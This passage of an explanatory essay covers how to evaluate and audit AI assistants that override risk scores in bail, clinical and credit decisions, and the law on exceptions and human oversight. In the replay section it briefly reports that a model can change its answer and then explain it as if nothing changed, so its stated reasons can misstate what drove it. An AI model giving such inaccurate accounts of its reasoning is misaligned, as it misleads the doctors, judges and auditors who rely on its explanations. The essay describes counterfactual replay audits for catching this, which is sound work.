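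In Dane County, the bail tool had not made the judge more accurate overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in accuracy either in cases where the tool had recommended cash bail or in cases where it had not. They then estimated that the best rule would have been to show the judge the tool's recommendation only for defendants with several high risk scores, and that this would have reduced the judge's error rate by about one percentage point.

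Researchers can also use data from such a trial to test a system that wasn't in it, although the result is a range instead of a single figure. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the tool's inputs to the language model Llama 3 and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did. Llama 3 is an old model and didn't read the case files, but a court that had kept those files could test a newer assistant on them in the same way.

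The average effect of showing an override can be small because people ignore it, or because they follow good and bad overrides equally. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) offers one way to separate these explanations, in an experiment on treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It withheld AI advice from each clinician on one random case out of four, and analysed cases with good advice separately from cases with poor advice.

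### Users change during a trial

Assigning cases at random works only if the advice in one case doesn't affect decisions in the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that it often does. A judge who sees a tool's advice in only half of her cases may largely ignore it to stay consistent, but she might rely on it if she saw it in every case.

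In one of their models, the chance that a judge follows advice she disagrees with is:

chance of following = b + a × share of past cases with advice

Suppose b is 0.3, a is 0.4, and following the advice every time would raise the detention rate by 20 percentage points. If the judge sees advice in half of her cases, she follows it 50% of the time, and the trial measures an effect of 10 points. If she always saw it, as in normal use, she would follow it 70% of the time and the effect would be 14 points, so the trial would underestimate the effect in normal use.

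A trial that hides half of the warnings can also overestimate their effect, because a judge who can deal with only so many warnings may pay less attention to each as their number grows. This seems a real risk for an assistant's overrides, since the volunteers in Noti and Chen's experiment followed advice more often when they saw less of it. In a third model, the judge trusts the tool less as she sees it make mistakes.

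Raji and Liu simulated these reactions with the Dane County data. Changing how often judges saw the advice altered the measured effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but had little impact for white men. Raji and Liu wrote the formulas for the judges' reactions themselves, so the simulation shows only how large the distortion might be. They also point out that the original trial checked for such effects using the order of cases, which could not have detected a reaction to the overall share of cases with advice.

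Trials rarely address this problem. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour. They propose assigning doctors rather than cases to different schedules. Some doctors always have the assistant, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. The invented figures below show what a hospital could learn in the sixth month.

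| Doctors' access to the assistant | Wrong decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Never | 20% |
| Starts this month | 14% |
| Since month one | 17% |
| Since month one, but withdrawn this month | 23% |

The assistant initially cuts errors by 6 points, but half of that benefit disappears as doctors get used to the assistant. Doctors who lose it do 3 points worse than those who never had it, which suggests they have lost some skill. A trial that compared only the first and third groups would show a benefit of 3 points but neither of these changes.

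This design needs many doctors. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing over-reliance, it beat random assignment of cases only with at least about 175 decision makers if full exposure raised agreement with the algorithm by 20 percentage points, or about 3,700 if it raised agreement by 5 points. A small hospital might do better to keep assigning cases at random but show the advice in 90% of them. By Wang and Baiocchi's formula for long trials, this would reduce the bias from over-reliance to a fifth of its size when advice is shown in 50% of cases, although having fewer cases without advice would make the estimate noisier.

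*Directional AI Advice* (2026) combines the two kinds of assignment in a trial of a chatbot for patients. The trial first assigned two-thirds of physicians to a group in which some patients would have chatbot access, then gave access to a random half of those physicians' patients. Comparing the patients in this group who didn't get access with the remaining physicians' patients can show whether the chatbot changed how physicians treat people who didn't use it. A hospital could use the same design to check whether an assistant's overrides affect cases where it doesn't override the rule.

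### Replaying a case

An assistant's stated reason may not be what changed its recommendation. The experiments with false findings showed that a model can change its answer and then explain the new one as if it had never given the old one. An auditor can check a stated reason by deleting the detail it cites from the file and running the case again.

Suppose the assistant raises the bleeding patient's risk from 3.4% to 10% and cites blood thinners. To test that reason, the auditor has to remove every mention of the drug from the file and have the assistant estimate the risk again. This includes indirect mentions, such as a clotting test that doctors order only for people who take the drug. If the estimate returns to about 3.4%, the stated reason is probably the real one. If it stays at 10%, something else in the file is enough to produce the override, and the auditor should not count the override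 as evidence about blood thinners.

Other replays change something that should make no difference. The auditor might change a defendant's race and name, rewrite a nurse's blunt note in a gentler style, or move a paragraph. The order of the paragraphs alone can matter, as order did for o3-pro's diagnoses of appendicitis. A person needs to check any rewritten note, because "refused treatment" and "decided against treatment for now" may describe different events.

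A model can give different answers to the same file, so the auditor should first rerun unaltered files to see how often the recommendation changes anyway. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose changing the stated race in 1,000 files alters 40 recommendations. If 20 become harsher and 20 more lenient, the changes may be noise, but chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 harsher and 10 more lenient only about twice in 1,000 tries.

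Passing this test doesn't prove that race has no influence, because the neighbourhood, the school or the officer's choice of words may still indicate a person's race. Replays also show only which details change the assistant's estimate, not whether those details predict the outcome. Checking whether the assistant gives blood thinners the right weight requires data on outcomes.

### Why the results must be split

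Upward and downward overrides need separate audits because an upward override is useful when the patients' outcome rate is above the threshold, and a downward override when it is below. Suppose the threshold is 30% and an assistant makes 100 overrides in each direction. If 24 of the patients it moved up have the outcome, the upward overrides did harm, because 24% is below the threshold. If 12 of the patients it moved down have the outcome, the downward overrides were useful. The combined success rate would not show this difference, only that the assistant called the outcome correctly in 112 of 200 cases, or 56%.

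An audit also has to report results separately for each stated reason, so that good overrides made for one reason don't hide bad ones made for another. It should run the replays first, so that each override is grouped under the reason that actually produced it.

An audit should also report results separately for different groups of people. Suppose that 54 of 136 upward overrides (40%) prove right. The rate is 44% among the 100 patients who spoke to staff directly, but only 28% (10 of 36) among those who needed an interpreter. Perhaps the assistant misreads notes of interpreted conversations. But with only 36 patients, the true rate for this group could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 44%, so the hospital can't yet tell whether these overrides help or harm. Comparing how often the assistant overrides the rule in each group would not settle this, because a good assistant should make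 more upward overrides for a group whose risk the rule understates.

Each split increases the number of cases needed. If a group accounts for a tenth of upward overrides, collecting 136 from that group takes 1,360 overrides, or 27,200 cases at an override rate of 5%. Testing many combinations also produces false successes. Among 20 combinations of reason and group that only break even, about one will pass a 5% test by luck. The hospital should therefore choose the most important combinations before looking at the outcomes and confirm any surprising result on new cases.

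Hospitals that use the same version of an assistant could reach these numbers sooner by pooling their records, provided they define overrides the same way. For groups that remain too small, an auditor can still run replays by changing the relevant details in thousands of other patients' files, which doesn't require waiting for outcomes.

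## Who may depart from the rule, and is anyone owed an exception?

An audit can show whether overrides do more good than harm on average, but not whether a court or lender treated a particular person properly. Even if a risk score is accurate for most people, a defendant may object that the judge who detained him never asked whether it suited his case.

### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that this objection should have legal force. They say nobody should presume that a rule suits a particular person, however accurate it is on average. Before using a rule to harm someone, a decision maker must take care to exclude the possibility that the person is an exception. A cursory look is enough when little is at stake. When the harm could be severe, the decision maker should start by presuming that the person is an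 exception.

Cen and Raghavan find a precedent in American sentencing law. In 1976 the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the individual's character and record and the circumstances of the crime. In 2012 it extended this idea to juveniles facing life without parole. They think data-driven rules need similar limits, partly because of their scale. A manager who underrates an applicant keeps her from one job, but if many employers use the same screening program, its mistake can lead all of them to reject her.

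Whether a decision respects the right depends on three factors:

- **Individualization** is how much relevant information about the person the rule uses. Adding facts can help, but it also leaves fewer past cases that match the person closely, which can make the estimate less reliable.
- **Uncertainty** is partly a lack of information that someone could obtain, and partly unpredictability that no available fact could remove. A student's college results, for example, may depend on friends she hasn't met yet.
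- **Harm** determines how much individualization and certainty the decision requires. Even a rule that used every fact available at birth could not justify confining a newborn for life because it predicted that he would commit murder.

A rule can violate the right even when it gives the correct answer. If a judge sentenced people by tossing a coin, some of the sentences would be correct, but the method would still be unacceptable. A careful decision can also turn out to be wrong without violating anyone's right. This matters for detained defendants because they can't prove that they would have come to court.

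The harm factor overlaps with the decision threshold. If detention is very harmful, the threshold should be high for everyone, and no one needs an exception to benefit. The right adds a duty to look for relevant facts that the rule ignores and to ask how well the rule works for similar people, but looking may not help. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 60% risk of missing a hearing, and nothing in their files tells them apart. A rule that detains them all will be wrong in roughly 40 cases, but a judge can't release those defendants without releasing the rest.

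The right also fits some decisions better than others. Cen and Raghavan want an uncertain decision maker to choose the less harmful option, which for a defendant is clearly release. For the man with melaena, either going home or staying in hospital could be the more harmful choice. Most of the people Ontario staff moved into a higher risk category would presumably have preferred the rule.

### What exceptions cost other people

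The strongest reply to Cen and Raghavan is that officials don't grant exceptions equally, and that mistaken exceptions harm other people. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 22,000 bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates recommended either cash bail or release on a personal bond, which requires no money up front. In matched similar cases, the same magistrate ruled the same way 76% of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time.

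Simple formulas could predict most of each magistrate's decisions. Between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's cases fitted none of the best formulas, and the researchers checked a sample of these by hand. Every case in the sample involved a recording error, charges from outside the county missing from the data, or a specific detail the magistrate had mentioned. So the unusual decisions were generally not arbitrary, but a defendant's chance of release still depended heavily on who heard the case. The study doesn't show which magistrates were right.

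Harm to others is easy to overlook because the person asking for an exception is in the room. Suppose a court normally detains people whose risk of committing a new crime is above 30%, and judges release 100 people with a 40% risk because they seem sincere. If seeming sincere doesn't predict whether someone will commit a new crime, about 40 of them will. Nobody can name the victims in advance, so none of them can speak at the hearing. In lending, other borrowers may pay for bad exceptions through higher interest rates.

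Cen and Raghavan account for these interests in their procedure for challenging a decision. The person challenging it must first show that the decision maker failed to deal properly with harm, individualization or uncertainty. The decision maker can answer that a different decision would have required significant resources or harmed others disproportionately. The challenger can still win by proposing a better decision procedure that avoids those problems.

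Recht objects on moral grounds to judging decisions by averages at all. His proof that rules beat clinicians holds only once everyone has agreed to be scored that way, and the people affected have reason not to agree, because they care more about what happens to them than about the average. He adds that doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that the scoring leaves out, so we should be careful about removing their discretion.

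This is a good reason not to define the purpose of a hospital or court by what is convenient to measure. A doctor who keeps a dying patient at home with his family when a score recommends admission may be right even if the score predicts perfectly. But the objection gives no reason to think that doctors or judges predict better than a rule, and a worse average outcome means worse outcomes for some individuals. If overrides raise misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, as Angelova and colleagues estimated for bail judges, that is 24 more cases for every 1,000 people released, some of them with victims.

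People have a stronger claim to have someone read and check the details of their case than to get an exception. If a detail justifies releasing one defendant, it should also justify releasing others with the same score and detail. An assistant could make exceptions fairer by searching every file for that detail, including the files of people who had no lawyer to point it out.

### What the law requires of the person deciding

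The best-known American case on risk scores at sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis admitted driving a car that had been used in a shooting but denied taking part in it. He pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and to driving the car without its owner's consent. The judge consulted a risk score whose method was a trade secret and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that using the score violated his rights to an individualized sentence and to one based on accurate information, and that the tool unlawfully took account of his gender.

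The court ruled against Loomis. It held that including gender made the tool more accurate, and that he could have checked and disputed the information about himself. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Judges must also receive written warnings about the tool's weaknesses. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

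Cen and Raghavan object that accuracy is an average, so it can't show that the tool suited Loomis. They also think the court placed too great a burden on him, since a defendant can't verify the data used to build a secret tool.

The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with overrides. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The high-risk uses listed in Statewatch's *Annex I* include emergency patient triage, credit assessment and some assessments of the risk of reoffending. An assistant used for one of these purposes would probably be a high-risk system itself, so a doctor would need to be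 able to reject its advice as well as the statistical score.

Article 14 does not yet apply to these systems. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for uses such as credit assessment and law enforcement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Once it applies, Article 14 will give the overseer the ability to override the system, but it won't give a patient or borrower the right to an override or specify when one is justified.

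Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side, and contest the decision. This is close to what Cen and Raghavan want, although it guarantees a review rather than an exception.

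A company can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU, a lender had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but not the factors behind it or their weights, and said that lenders made the actual decisions. A German court saw a gap in the law, because SCHUFA might not have to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

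The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The same reasoning could apply to an AI assistant. If loan officers accept nearly all its recommendations, a court might treat those recommendations as the decisions, even though the officers are formally free to reject them.

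The EU may still amend the GDPR. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22, but EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that an early draft from the Council, which represents member states, appeared to drop those changes. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the changes were still only a proposal, with negotiations ahead.

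### Giving the applicant the real reason

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. If the score led to the refusal, the reasons must be factors that the score uses. If the applicant reached the qualifying score but the lender then refused her on judgement, the reasons must come from the facts considered in making that judgement.

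Suppose a loan applicant's score is high enough for approval, but an assistant finds a note that her largest customer has stopped ordering and recommends refusal. If the loan officer agrees for that reason, the lender can give it in the refusal letter, and the applicant can reply that the orders have resumed. But if the note's harsh tone led the assistant to recommend refusal, and the officer accepted the recommendation without an independent reason, the letter would cite a true fact that didn't cause the refusal. Before sending the letter, the lender could run the case through the assistant again without that fact to see whether it still recommends refusal.

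American law on medical software raises a similar problem. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is exempt from being classed as a medical device only if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration relaxed its guidance for software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but the independent review condition is set by statute.

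A doctor can check a bleeding score by adding up the points. She can also check an assistant's claim that a patient takes apixaban if the assistant cites the entry in the medication list. But she has little way to check a fluent paragraph about the patient's "overall picture".

### Details that the rule leaves out on purpose

An assistant that looks for facts missing from a score needs to know why they are missing. A fact may be missing because nobody had reliable data on it, or because using it would be illegal or unfair.

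| Why the score omits the detail | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had reliable data when building the rule | A bleeding patient takes blood thinners | Consider it, with evidence of how much it matters |
| It adds nothing to the prediction | A defendant has no telephone number | Ignore it |
| The law forbids its use | A loan applicant is pregnant | Ignore it, even if it would improve the prediction |
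| The institution considers it unfair | A defendant comes from a poor neighbourhood | Ignore it unless the institution changes its policy |

Regulation B bars lenders from assuming that an applicant will lose income because she may have children. A scoring model has no input for pregnancy, but a loan officer may mention it in the notes. An assistant could then lower its estimate of the applicant's future income, even though no one decided to use that fact.

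The law allows some facts to be used in a statistical rule but not in an override. Regulation B lets a validated scoring system use an applicant's age, as long as age doesn't count against people aged 62 or over. A lender that relies on judgement may consider age only to assess something relevant to credit, such as whether the applicant will retire before the loan ends. Any method that isn't a validated scoring system counts as judgement, so an assistant's free reading of a file probably does too.

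European law also restricts what an assistant may use. Under Article 22, an automated decision generally can't rely on sensitive data such as health, ethnic origin or religion without explicit consent or a law that allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The German law at issue in the SCHUFA case let an unpaid debt affect an agency's score only under certain conditions, such as when a court had confirmed the debt or the debtor had acknowledged it. If an assistant recommended refusal because of an angry letter about a disputed bill, it would be using the kind of evidence that the law kept out of the score.

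Laws differ on which facts a decision may take into account. The Wisconsin court allowed a sentencing tool to use gender because this improved accuracy, while American credit law forbids lenders to count an applicant's sex against her. An assistant therefore can't assume it may use a fact just because the fact is predictive. Institutions should list the forbidden facts for each kind of decision and, where possible, remove them from the file before the assistant reads it.

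### Who gets the blame

A doctor who rejects a validated score may have to justify that decision in court. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) examines when English law would allow or require doctors to rely on AI. English courts generally don't find a doctor negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, as long as that opinion has a logical basis. Guidance from a body such as NICE is strong evidence of accepted practice. A doctor who departs from it isn't automatically negligent, but she has to explain why.

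Berz argues that greater average accuracy can't by itself create a duty to follow AI. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, and it may do worse for kinds of patients that were rare in its training data. Doctors must not use a system that lacks regulatory approval or is unsuitable for the patient. A duty to follow a system's advice can arise only if the system is approved, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation.

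Even then, a doctor may depart from the advice if she can point to something about the patient or a recognised limitation of the tool. Vague unease is not enough. Berz also thinks courts may draw conclusions against a hospital that fails to keep records that would explain what happened.

Her argument covers analytical systems that make predictions from medical data and explicitly excludes generative AI. But it suggests that if a doctor abandoned an endorsed score on the advice of an assistant nobody had endorsed for that purpose, a court might find that advice a weak justification. The doctor would be much safer if she had confirmed the case detail herself and recorded why it made the score unreliable for this patient.

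Jurors may also care about how a doctor reached a decision. *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026) describes an experiment by Michael Bruno and colleagues with 282 mock jurors. All read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI system had correctly flagged, leaving the patient with permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's warning. In the other, he read it first without the AI and again after the warning. Nearly 75% of jurors found that he had failed in his duty of care in the first version, compared with 53% in the second.

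In an earlier experiment with the same case, the team found that jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if he had agreed with the AI than if he had disagreed. Telling jurors about the AI's error rates also changed their views. The cases were hypothetical and had no expert witnesses or jury deliberation, so the percentages may not carry over to court. But Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says radiologists already feel pressure not to disagree with AI, which can lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies.

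An assistant could add to this pressure. Each time it recommends admitting a patient whose score supports discharge, it creates a written warning that a lawyer can show to a jury. A doctor who expects this may admit the patient even if she thinks the assistant is wrong. Recording her own assessment before she sees the advice may protect her, as the second reading protected the radiologist.
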